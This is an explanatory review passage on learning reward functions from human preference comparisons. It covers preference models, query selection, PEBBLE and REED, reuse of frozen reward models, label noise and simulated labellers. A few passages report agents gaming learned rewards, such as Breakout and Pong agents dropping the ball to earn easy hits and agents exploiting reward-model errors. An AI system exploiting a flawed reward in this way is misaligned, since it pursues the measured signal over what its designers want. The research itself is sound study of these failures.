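Suppose people answer by regret, but the program fits their answers as partial returns, as most systems would. The program fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips explain the choices. Regret is a sum over steps, so the number fitted to each step is minus its regret. This quantity, Q\* − V\*, is called the optimal advantage, and it is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. In the robot's room, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the program learns 0 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away from it.

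An agent can often use these numbers as if they were rewards. Marklund and Van Roy, extending an earlier result by Knox and colleagues, show that replacing the reward with the advantage changes every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The agent's task may even become easier, because it can choose well by looking only at the next step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found some support for this in the delivery game. With larger training sets, a partial return model fitted to answers from people trained to judge by regret produced near-optimal policies more often than the same model fitted to the other groups' answers.

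But an advantage is specific to one environment. If someone locks the door and opens another on the opposite side, a robot maximizing the true reward of −1 per step still gets out, while one maximizing the learned numbers goes to the locked door. The missing constant is a problem here too, because adding the same bonus to every learned number can again make standing still more rewarding than leaving.

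Marklund and Van Roy also analysed the other combinations of how people choose and what the program assumes. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals after unlimited comparisons in each case.

| How the person chooses | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as regret | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct |
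| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bottom-left entry may be surprising, since the partial return model can produce the wrong reward even when the viewer's expectations are entirely correct. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the clip of the first ends in a state worth 1 and the clip of the second ends in a state worth −1. The viewer adds the two amounts for each clip and prefers the first, which totals 1, to the second, which totals −0.5. If this pair comes up often enough, the program wrongly assigns the first action a higher reward. Regret avoids this mistake because it subtracts the value of the starting state, so a clip gets credit only for what its actions changed.

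Assuming that people judge clips by regret can also fail. Marklund and Van Roy describe an agent in a good state, where staying brings a tiny penalty and leaving brings none. Leaving takes it to a bad state, where every action brings a penalty of 1. A person who compares single steps by partial return prefers leaving, because that step has no penalty. A program based on the regret assumption then treats leaving as the better decision, and the agent moves to the bad state.

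### A viewer who is wrong about the room

Anyone who judges a clip by its likely consequences has to rely on beliefs about the environment. In the earlier example of two robots that start 10 steps from the door, suppose the viewer mistakes a cupboard 4 steps behind them for a second exit. The robot that walks 3 steps towards the door ends up 7 steps from both the door and the cupboard, while the one that walks 3 steps away ends up 1 step from the cupboard. Under the viewer's beliefs, the bootstrapped returns are −10 and −4, so the predicted preference is now 99.8% for the robot walking away from the door. The viewer still wants the robot to leave quickly, just as a better-informed viewer would.

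A partial return model fitted to such answers assigns reward to the steps towards the cupboard themselves. A regret model that uses the correct map of the room fits the answers if walking to the cupboard is a good decision, and the obvious way to make it one is to place a large reward inside. A robot trained on either model's reward function goes to the cupboard.

The bootstrapped return model can learn two functions from the answers, a reward r and an expectation V. Ideally, r is −1 for every step and V is high near the cupboard. The program can then discard V, plan with r and the correct map, and send the robot out through the door. It can separate the two functions because r is counted at every step, while V is counted only once, at the end of the clip. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the answer depends only on the rewards inside the clips.

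Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function can express the person's preferences between complete futures, and if the person judges every clip by imagining how it would continue under one fixed set of beliefs, even mistaken ones. In its basic form, the theorem also requires the person to believe that a clip has no permanent effect on the distant future, which is a poor description of someone watching a robot that might break.

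They tested the method on a simulated robot in a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward only in the top right corner. Two simulated choosers shared this goal. One knew that the robot could not pass through the walls, while the other believed it could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the opposite side, so it gave a high value to every corner. From clips of length three, the program recovered nearly the same reward function for both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 labels for an entire Atari game, but their neural network could generalise between similar situations, while this program learned a separate number for each cell.

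The experiment confirms that the program can recover r and V when the choosers follow the model exactly, but it involved no humans. Marklund and Van Roy also took the chooser who understood the walls and multiplied its expectations by 2, 4 and 8. Learning became much slower because what the chooser expected after the clip increasingly outweighed what happened in it. Using only pairs of clips that ended in the same state removed this effect and sped up learning.

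Bootstrapped return also fails to separate goals from beliefs if people judge by regret, as the table indicates. The false belief then affects the score of every step, and the program learns it as part of r. Knox and colleagues tested a version of bootstrapped return that uses the best achievable future return, and on their human data the regret model learned rewards that were at least as good. So the separation is mathematically sound, but it depends on people choosing by bootstrapped return, which the available human evidence does not favour. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would let the model also cover regret in predictable environments, but they did not test it.

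### Changing the people instead of the model

Researchers can also try to get people to answer the way the program assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They first taught every participant the reward function, so they could check how closely the answers followed a preference model and how good the learned rewards were.

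In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody had to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw them, people's choices moved clearly towards the preference model based on the number shown. Reward functions learned from those choices also led to near-optimal driving more often. This works only as a demonstration, because both numbers are calculated from the reward function, which isn't known yet when preferences are collected to learn it.

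Next, the researchers trained people to calculate one of the two scores, with 10 people in each group. Answers again moved towards the taught model. Compared with the untrained group, training in regret improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return made them worse. This result doesn't match the researchers' conclusion that all the training produced better rewards. They attribute the worse rewards to the gaps in what partial-return labels can reveal. People who calculated the scores more accurately did not follow the taught model significantly more closely, so the training may have worked by changing what people paid attention to.

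In practice, a labeller would have to learn the method on one task and use it on another. When people trained on the van task then judged a spaceship game with different rewards, the partial return training still affected their answers but the regret training did not. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The regret group's answers also had less room to change, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

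The easiest change was to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Nine people instead saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards partial return, and another nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret. The partial-return wording had a small but statistically significant effect, and the regret wording had no significant effect, but the learned rewards improved in both cases. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, but the question significantly shifted answers towards regret.

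These results are fragile because each group had nine or ten people. The significance tests also compare individual answers, and each person gave dozens, so a few unusual participants could strongly influence them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change only how a person turns a reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. This is plausible within the experiments, because everyone learned the same rewards and the researchers concluded, after checking, that the extra training had not taught people those rewards better. If they are right, asking about immediate outcomes produces different answers because it is a different question, and a program given the question people answered can interpret their answers correctly.

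Outside the experiments, labellers rarely have a fixed formula in mind. Someone who watches a robot near a child may still be working out how much caution matters as they answer. Training that person to consider only immediate outcomes could make them ignore the danger, and researchers would have no true reward function with which to detect the omission. The experiments measured how well the van drove under rewards that the researchers had chosen, so they don't show whether the training would clarify or alter a preference that is still forming. A better test would let people choose their own goals, train one agent on their answers to each question, and ask them which agent they would rather keep. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answer. In the case of a lottery, outcome-based answers would show that winning is better than losing, and decision-based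 answers would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Watching to the end

A viewer who sees both trajectories in full doesn't have to guess how they end, even if they think the cupboard is an exit. Suppose the first robot walks its 10 steps to the door, and the second walks 3 steps away and then 13 back. The returns are −10 and −16, the regrets are 0 and 6, and all three models predict the same 99.8% preference for the first robot.

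Knox and colleagues show that regret and partial return agree in this way only if both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. If the starting states differ, a robot that takes the shortest route from 10 steps away has a return of −10, while one that starts 4 steps away but takes 6 steps has a return of −6. The second robot has a higher return despite also having higher regret. When chance is involved, a viewer can either admire a lucky gamble or disapprove of it. Some tasks, such as keeping a building warm, have no end.

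Whole trajectories also make it harder to work out which moment led to the preference (the credit-assignment problem). Suppose two robots each take 60 steps to cross a room, one hits a chair on step 20, and the viewer prefers the one that doesn't. Under the partial return formula, this preference raises the predicted reward of all 60 steps in the clean crossing and lowers that of all 60 in the other, each by the same amount. It takes further comparisons to learn that 59 of the steps in the crossing with the collision were harmless. A three-step clip around the collision would have narrowed the search to three steps. Christiano and colleagues' finding that longer clips provide more information per clip but less per frame is consistent with this. Whole runs also take people longer to judge.

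The choice therefore depends on which error is more likely to matter. In a short task with a clear ending, such as putting a can in a bin, people can watch whole runs, which leave little to guess. In a long task, clips make better use of people's time, but the program has to assume something about what viewers expect next. Pairs of short clips with the same start state and the same end state are a compromise when actions have predictable results, because the values of those states cancel out and all three models make the same prediction. Such pairs are common in a small grid, but a robot with dozens of joints will almost never pass through exactly the same state twice, so researchers would have to use clips that start and end in similar positions.

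## Reducing the number of human labels

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people saw less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model predicted the rewards for the rest. Its predictions get worse as training makes the agent's behaviour less like the labelled clips, so people have to add new labels more often for tasks with more stages.

Each new task also needs its own set of labels. The seven Atari games took 5,500 human labels each, or 38,500 in total, and the labels for Pong couldn't help an agent play Breakout. Even for a single robot, a reward model that recognises a good backflip is no use for teaching it to walk.

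Researchers have tried asking more useful questions, learning more from each answer, reusing trained reward models and having another program answer the questions. Most of the measured savings come from tests with simulated labellers, so they are stronger evidence of how well the algorithms work than of how much human work they would save.

### Asking where the reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers collected so far. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they planned to show. Each model predicted which clip in a pair the labeller would prefer, and they showed the labeller the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

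Suppose the three models predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a labeller prefers clip 1. The variance of these predictions is 0.107. They can't all be right, so the labeller's answer should correct at least one of them. If all three models predict 0.5 for another pair, the variance is zero and the pair goes to the bottom of the list, even though the predictions favour neither clip.

Those three predictions of 0.5 could be correct. If the clips are equally good, the labeller's choice is close to a coin toss, and the models learn little from it. But the models may also have missed a difference that a person would easily notice, such as the robot knocking over a vase in one clip, when no earlier labelled clip had included that vase. All three models learned from overlapping samples of the same answers, so they are likely to miss the same differences, and measuring their disagreement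 can't detect a difference that all three miss.

In tests with simulated labels, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called the disagreement rule a crude approximation. Ideally, people would label the pair whose label would improve the agent most, but finding that pair would require predicting how the agent would behave after each possible label.

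In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) got similarly mixed results with simulated robots. Choosing pairs by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on Quadruped, a four-legged robot that has to walk, but no better on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah. The results followed the same pattern for entropy, a rule that picks the pairs with a predicted probability closest to 50%. Entropy would rank the two pairs in the example equally, because the average prediction is 50% for both.

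### Measuring what an answer would teach

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, chose questions by information gain, which estimates how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about the reward model:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0 for a prediction of 0 or 1. For the predictions 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the gain is 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) / 3, or about 0.35 bits. For three predictions of 0.5, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, so this rule doesn't uncover shared blind spots either.

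Information gain improves on measuring disagreement only by which clip each model predicts is better. Predictions of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.55 split three models two to one, as do predictions of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95, so the two pairs of clips rank equally by vote count. But the predictions in the first case are all close to 0.5, and the information gain is only 0.006 bits, compared with 0.65 bits in the second.

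The estimate is better with many plausible reward models, but training each separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, trains one network briefly on eight labelled pairs and records how its weights move. The network has several thousand weights, but the method keeps only 200 directions in which they moved. It maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions along those directions and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. To get 100 plausible reward models, the method draws 100 positions from the distribution and converts each back into a full set of weights.

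The main experiments covered 12 tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. In each run, a simulated labeller answered 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by how well it predicted held-out answers over the whole run. PreferenceEKF beat three of the four alternatives and roughly tied with the fourth, which took about 780 minutes compared with PreferenceEKF's 12.

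Choosing the questions contributed little to this success. PreferenceEKF scored 0.01 higher with chosen questions than with random ones, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). An ensemble of five separately trained models gained much more from choosing, 0.12, but still finished 0.05 behind PreferenceEKF. By these averages, PreferenceEKF with random questions would beat the ensemble with chosen ones. How a method learned from answers therefore mattered at least as much as which questions it asked. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random questions.

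They then repeated the test with answers from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for one person's preferences can't represent. If half of the workers value speed and the other half value caution, more answers about fast and careful robots won't settle which is better. But people may also judge clips by a different rule from the simulated labeller, which followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with 5–15% of its answers wrong. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

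Better predictions of answers also didn't produce better agents. Zhou and Biyik used the reward models learned from simulated labels to train policies on fixed datasets of old trajectories. The policies performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model, and they matched or fell slightly below policies trained on the true reward. This kind of test can miss differences between reward models, because an algorithm given only expert trajectories may copy them and ignore the reward. Zhou and Biyik therefore also trained policies with every reward set to zero, and on most tasks these did worse than policies trained on the true reward. The reward thus mattered on most tasks, but the methods' predictions didn't differ enough to change the result.

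### Reusing old experience

Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE method reduces the need for labels mainly by changing how the agent learns between them. The algorithms that Christiano and colleagues chose work with a changing reward, but they learn from the current policy's experience and need a great deal of it. Other algorithms need much less because they keep all past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. However, each stored step carries the reward that the reward model assigned at the time, which may be out of date if the model has since changed.

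PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step each time it updates the reward model. Suppose an early model gave a robot a reward of 1 for spinning on the spot because it had not yet learned to distinguish turning from progress. If the updated model gives the same movement 0 after a few more comparisons, PEBBLE changes the stored 1 to 0. One new comparison can therefore correct the rewards of thousands of old steps.

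The other half of PEBBLE's method is to train the agent to seek variety before anyone answers a question. An untrained agent moves at random, and clips of random twitching are hard to judge and cover few situations. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the agent's current state and one of the nearest states in the store, so the reward is higher in places unlike any the agent has visited. By the time the questions start, the clips show a range of more coherent movements.

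With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE performed as well on Quadruped, Walker and Cheetah as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 labels, fell short of its own algorithm trained on the true reward. On Quadruped, recalculating the stored rewards improved PEBBLE's performance significantly, and the early search for variety added a further gain. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six simulated manipulation tasks. Christiano and colleagues used half of PEBBLE's 1,400 labels per robotics task, but their robots and simulators were different, so the counts don't show which method is more efficient.

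Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves, about one-second clips. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, and Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. In another trial, an agent trained on Walker's standard reward function achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg, and 200 human answers were enough to train a new agent to use both. The method seems to save a lot of human time, but, as with the 2017 backflips, the labellers were the researchers and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

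### Learning what actions do

A standard reward model is trained only on labelled clips, which leaves out most of the agent's experience. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes REED, a method that also uses the unlabelled experience by training part of the reward model to predict what happens next.

The network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers called a representation, and uses it to predict a similar representation of the next state. It trains on every step in the store, which requires no labels because the store already contains the next state. A simple final layer then converts the representation of the state and action into a reward, which is trained on human or simulated preferences in the usual way.

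This helps because different actions can have the same outcome. A robot may regain its balance by bending either its knee or its hip. If both movements lead to the same upright position, a network trained to predict outcomes may learn to represent them similarly, so a preference for one can raise the predicted reward of the other.

Metcalf and colleagues tested two ways of training the prediction. The distillation version makes the predicted representation as similar as possible to the real one, while the contrastive version must also distinguish the real next state from other candidates. They added each version to PEBBLE and compared them with three other extensions. SURF treats some of the reward model's predictions as labels for pairs nobody has compared, and trains on altered copies of the clips. RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the reward model is uncertain. Meta-Reward-Net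 takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward model.

The table shows the true reward each agent earned as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned, averaged over training. All labels came from a simulated labeller that made no mistakes, and each result is the mean of ten runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
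|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
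| Arm, Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | Collapses | 0.49 |
| Arm, Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | Collapses | 0.65 |
| Arm, Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | Collapses | 0.21 |
| Arm, Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | Collapses | 0.47 |

Metcalf and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500. The better version of REED with 50 labels beats PEBBLE with 500 on Quadruped (0.65 against 0.56), but does worse on Walker (0.66 against 0.74) and Cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). They also report in the abstract that REED reaches 83% of the true-reward performance on Quadruped with 50 labels, but in the detailed results that figure is for Meta-Reward-Net. REED's results with 50 labels also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations between 0.16 and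 0.28 on the three tasks.

Even so, REED improved PEBBLE considerably when labels were scarce, and a control experiment suggests that predicting the next state was the reason. Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one based on altered copies of images. On Walker, the replacement task multiplied PEBBLE's score by 4.2 with 1,000 labels but made almost no difference with 50 (5.6% against 5.5%), whereas REED helped with both amounts.

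The gains were smaller for the robot arm. Its successive observations look nearly the same, so the distillation version could succeed by giving every state an identical representation and ignoring the actions. This collapse, shown in the table, leaves the reward model with no useful information. The contrastive version was more robust, but the best score on Sweep Into was only 0.48 after 10,000 labels. REED also takes more computing time, and it can overfit if the agent learns slowly and fills the store with similar steps.

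### Training a new agent on an old reward

Reusing a finished reward model should save the most labels. If a better learning algorithm appears, a team could use it to train a new agent on the old reward model without collecting more labels. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing learned reward models and using each one to train agents from scratch.

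One experiment used the Half-Cheetah robot and simulated labels. The original agent learned alongside the reward model. The experiment varied how long this agent trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of eight million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, it produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained for longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

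The difference probably comes from the mix of behaviour in the labelled clips. An agent with a large training budget soon moves well, so most of its clips show good running. With a small budget, the clips cover bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward models from the larger budgets became good at judging fast runners but poor at guiding untrained agents. The original agent avoided this problem because the reward model was trained on clumsy movement while the agent was still clumsy. A new agent also starts out clumsy, but the model it learns from has since specialised in fast running.

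If this is right, some ways of keeping a reward model up to date could make it harder to reuse. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. After 5,500 labels, the training set no longer includes roughly the first 2,500, which contain most of the comparisons between beginners' mistakes. Discarding early labels helps the current agent, but anyone who wants to reuse the reward model would have reason to keep them.

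A second experiment used a small grid with two rooms and a narrow doorway between them. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the reward models were trained on few comparisons of behaviour in the outer room, and individual models sometimes assigned high rewards to places there. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The five models made different errors in the outer room, so averaging them left fewer extreme values that could attract an agent.

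The averaging hardly affected the original agents, so tests on them alone would have missed its benefit. It is unclear how widely averaging would help, because the grid is tiny and the amount of training between comparisons had no significant effect there, although it mattered a lot for Half-Cheetah. Ibarz and colleagues found failures of this kind on Atari games in 2018, but McKinney and colleagues caution that the cause may be different in more complex tasks.

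Retraining is less risky if the new agent can't move far from the labelled behaviour. Zhou and Biyik's policies also learned from frozen reward models and performed well, but they trained on the same collections of trajectories that the labelled clips came from, so they had little opportunity to exploit errors elsewhere. A new agent exploring on its own isn't limited in this way. Before relying on an old reward model, a team can train several agents on it from different random starts and watch what they do, which takes computing time but no new comparisons.

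### Letting a vision-language model answer

A vision-language model can label clips in place of a person, as it did for the simulated robotic arm in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. The model receives images from two clips and a written description of the task, then chooses between them. This could save more human work than choosing better questions, because a person might not have to answer most of them. However, the reward model then learns how the vision-language model applies the description, which may differ from what the person who wrote it wanted.

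A useful test would compare the labelling model's choices with people's on the same pairs, then check how well the trained agent does the task. The agreement rate alone can be misleading because it doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose the model agrees with people on 90% of 10,000 pairs. If the 1,000 errors are scattered at random, correct answers about similar clips will mostly outweigh them. But if the errors are concentrated in clips where the robot scrapes the floor, because the scratches are too small to see in the images, the reward model learns that scraping is harmless, and more labels from the same labelling model would only reinforce the mistake.

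A model's agreement with people can also fall during training as the pairs become harder to judge. Early pairs might show one robot falling over and another walking. Later pairs might show two competent walks that differ only in how close the robot comes to a child.

People would therefore still have to say what they want and check whether the labels reflect it. The check can require fairly few human labels. If the true rate of agreement is 90%, a random sample of about 140 pairs will usually estimate it to within five percentage points. But the sample must come from the agent's current behaviour, and people have to repeat the check as that behaviour changes. They also need to look separately for rare and serious events. If the robot hits someone in one clip out of 1,000, a random sample of 140 pairs (280 clips) has about a 76% chance of missing every collision.

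## Labelling mistakes and simulated labellers

A labeller's answer can look wrong for several reasons. Suppose a researcher writes a reward for the robot crossing a room, giving one point for every metre it moves towards the door, and checks a labeller's choices against that reward. The labeller may slip, meaning to choose the faster robot but pressing the wrong key. If the robots cover 1.9 and 2.0 metres, the labeller may guess wrong because the difference is too small to see. The labeller may also choose the slower robot on purpose, because the faster one nearly hit a child.

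A labeller can disagree with the written reward, which serves as the benchmark, because of a slip, a close call or different criteria. The disagreement rate counts all three alike, so a rate of 15% could consist mostly of any of them. Scattered slips and wrong guesses between almost equally good clips usually do little harm. But if people keep choosing the robot that avoids the child, the reward model learns to prefer it. The written reward is wrong in this case, yet people's choices are counted as errors because they disagree with it.

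Researchers can partly separate these causes, though most studies report only the total. If a labeller sees the same pair again, a slip will usually disappear, while a choice based on a different criterion will usually stay the same. Close calls should cluster where the benchmark gives both clips similar scores.

### How often people and benchmarks disagree

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to distinguish labelling mistakes from the use of different criteria. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They estimated that contractors made mistakes in 5–10% of labels, but did not explain how they counted mistakes. To test the effect, they added mistakes to the labels of a simulated labeller that used the game score. Mistake rates of 5–10% had little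 effect on performance in most games but seriously reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

This is probably because the player in Montezuma's Revenge seldom scores, so most pairs contain no reward in either clip and the model learns little from them. If one pair in 50 contained a reward, only 136 of 6,800 labels would be informative. Mistakes on 5% of all pairs would make 340 labels wrong.

Some of the trouble with human labels came from labellers' preferences rather than from slips. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller also penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. Labellers also tried to help by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but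 this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. Human labels did clearly worse than simulated ones in these three games, about as well in most others, and better only in BeamRider.

Other studies have found larger gaps. In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared human answers with a program's on two tasks, finding a way through four rooms and pushing a block with a robot arm. The answers disagreed 10% to 20% of the time. People compared intermediate goals for the agent instead of clips, so the figure may not apply to video. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to human error but did not test for other causes.

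Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues showed each pair of clips of the two-legged Walker robot to 50 people and used the majority answer (*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, 2024). Cheng, Xiong and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach the one-legged Hopper to do backflips, and told them only the goal (*RIME*, 2024).

| Study | What people compared | Benchmark | Disagreement |
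|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari clips | Not stated | 5–10%, reported as mistakes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Intermediate goals | Hand-written reward based on distance | 10–20% |
| Metcalf and colleagues, first round | Walker clips, majority of 50 people | Standard task reward | 25% for walking, 29% for standing, 42% for running |
| Cheng and colleagues | Hopper clips | Hand-written backflip reward | Nearly 40% |

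Random slips cannot explain the Walker figures, because a majority vote of 50 people would almost never be wrong even if each person slipped 10% of the time. Ties explain some of the gap, since the crowd called some pairs equal and the program never did. The rest must come mainly from close calls and different criteria.

The backflip figure is also too high to consist only of slips. If 40% of the answers were reversed at random, each answer would carry at most 1 − H(0.4) = 0.03 bits of information about the hand-written reward, or about 3 bits for all 100 answers. Three bits can pick one option out of eight, which hardly seems enough to teach a backflip, yet the robot learned to do several in a row. More likely, many disagreements were about close pairs, or the students had their own consistent idea of a good backflip.

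### Assuming that some answers are random

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for mistakes, but it makes them very rare when the gap between two clips is large. This suits close calls. It doesn't suit slips, because a distracted person can also press the wrong key when the better clip is obvious. Ibarz and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017:

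P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

P is the Bradley–Terry probability, and P′ replaces it in the loss. Half of the random answers pick the better clip by luck, so the formula implies that people choose the worse clip in about 5% of obvious pairs.

If the predicted rewards of two clips differ by 4, P is 98.2% and P′ is 0.9 × 0.982 + 0.05 = 93.4%. If the labeller chooses the clip with the lower predicted reward, the loss is −ln 0.066 = 2.7 instead of −ln 0.018 = 4.0. That answer also changes the model much less, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap falls from 0.98 to 0.24. With a gap of 10, the slope falls from almost 1 to less than 0.001, so the answer has almost no effect.

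This protects the model from slips on obvious pairs. But if a labeller rejects a fast robot because of a child the model has not learned to detect, and the model predicts a large gap in the fast robot's favour, that answer also has little effect.

### Filtering out suspicious labels

Filtering methods go further and decide which individual labels to use. RIME relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label with a high loss is therefore more likely to be a mistake. Cheng and colleagues train only on labels whose loss is below

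threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + βs

Here ρ is the highest loss among the labels trusted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and α is 0.5. The factor β falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter. The method also uses a second, fixed threshold of 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. It assumes that a label with a loss above this is the wrong way round and reverses it. It leaves out labels with losses between the two thresholds.

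If ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the threshold is 2.30 + 0.05 + 1.5 = 3.85 at the start and 2.85 once β has fallen to 1. A label with a loss of 3, meaning the model gave that answer a 5% chance, passes at the start but not at the end. A label is reversed only if the model gave that answer less than a 0.1% chance.

An untrained reward model provides no basis for judging labels, so before asking any questions, RIME trains it to predict PEBBLE's reward for variety.

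In tests where a program reversed 30% of the correct answers, a robot arm trained with RIME pressed a button in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for PEBBLE. On a hammering task, the success rates were 59% and 9%. A simpler filter that dropped up to 30% of the labels, choosing those with the highest loss, reached 74% on the button task and 38% on the hammering task. Filtering still required many labels. RIME's 80% on the button task took 20,000 labels, and with 10,000 its success rate fell to 39%.

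These tests favour filtering because every reversed label in them was wrong. When people do the labelling, a label that contradicts the model may reflect something the model hasn't learned yet. Suppose a reward model has seen hundreds of comparisons in which the faster robot won, and a child appears in the room for the first time. The labeller chooses the slower robot, and the loss is high. RIME may drop the label or, if the loss exceeds 6.9, reverse it and train the model to prefer the faster robot. The looser threshold early in training is meant to tolerate unfamiliar behaviour, but some situations appear only after the agent has become competent, when the filter is stricter.

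Selecting the labels people agree on most can also produce worse policies. After the first round of Walker labels, Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. They measured each policy's return as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. For walking, the high-agreement pairs gave 0.56 and the random pairs 0.87. For standing, the figures were 0.55 and 0.66, and for running 1.08 and 1.01, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The low-agreement pairs did worst on all three tasks, so agreement is some indication of label quality. But people probably agree most on obvious pairs, from which the model learns less.

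It would be safer to use a filter to choose which questions to ask again. If people slip on 10% of answers, independently each time, they will make the same slip twice on only 1% of pairs. A contrary answer that someone repeats on a second viewing is therefore much more likely to be deliberate, or at least to reflect how the clips look to that person.

### Programs that imitate imperfect labellers

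Most papers avoid these difficulties by using a program as the labeller, in large part because human labelling takes so much time. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared two algorithms on four tasks with six kinds of simulated labeller, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 training runs. At 1,000 labels per run and four seconds per label, people would have needed over 500 hours to provide the labels.

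The usual program always picks the clip with the higher true reward. B-Pref calls it the oracle and adds five imperfect versions, built from two formulas:

S = the sum over steps of γ^(H−t) × r_t

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(βS₁) / (exp(βS₁) + exp(βS₂))

H is the number of steps in the clip and r_t is the true reward at step t. The second formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with β as the inverse temperature. The choice is random at β = 0 and approaches the oracle's as β grows. Each version changes one setting of the oracle.

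| Version | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Picks clip 1 with probability P | β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight, then picks the higher S | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistaken | Reverses the oracle's answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips' total rewards are below a threshold | Threshold above 0 |
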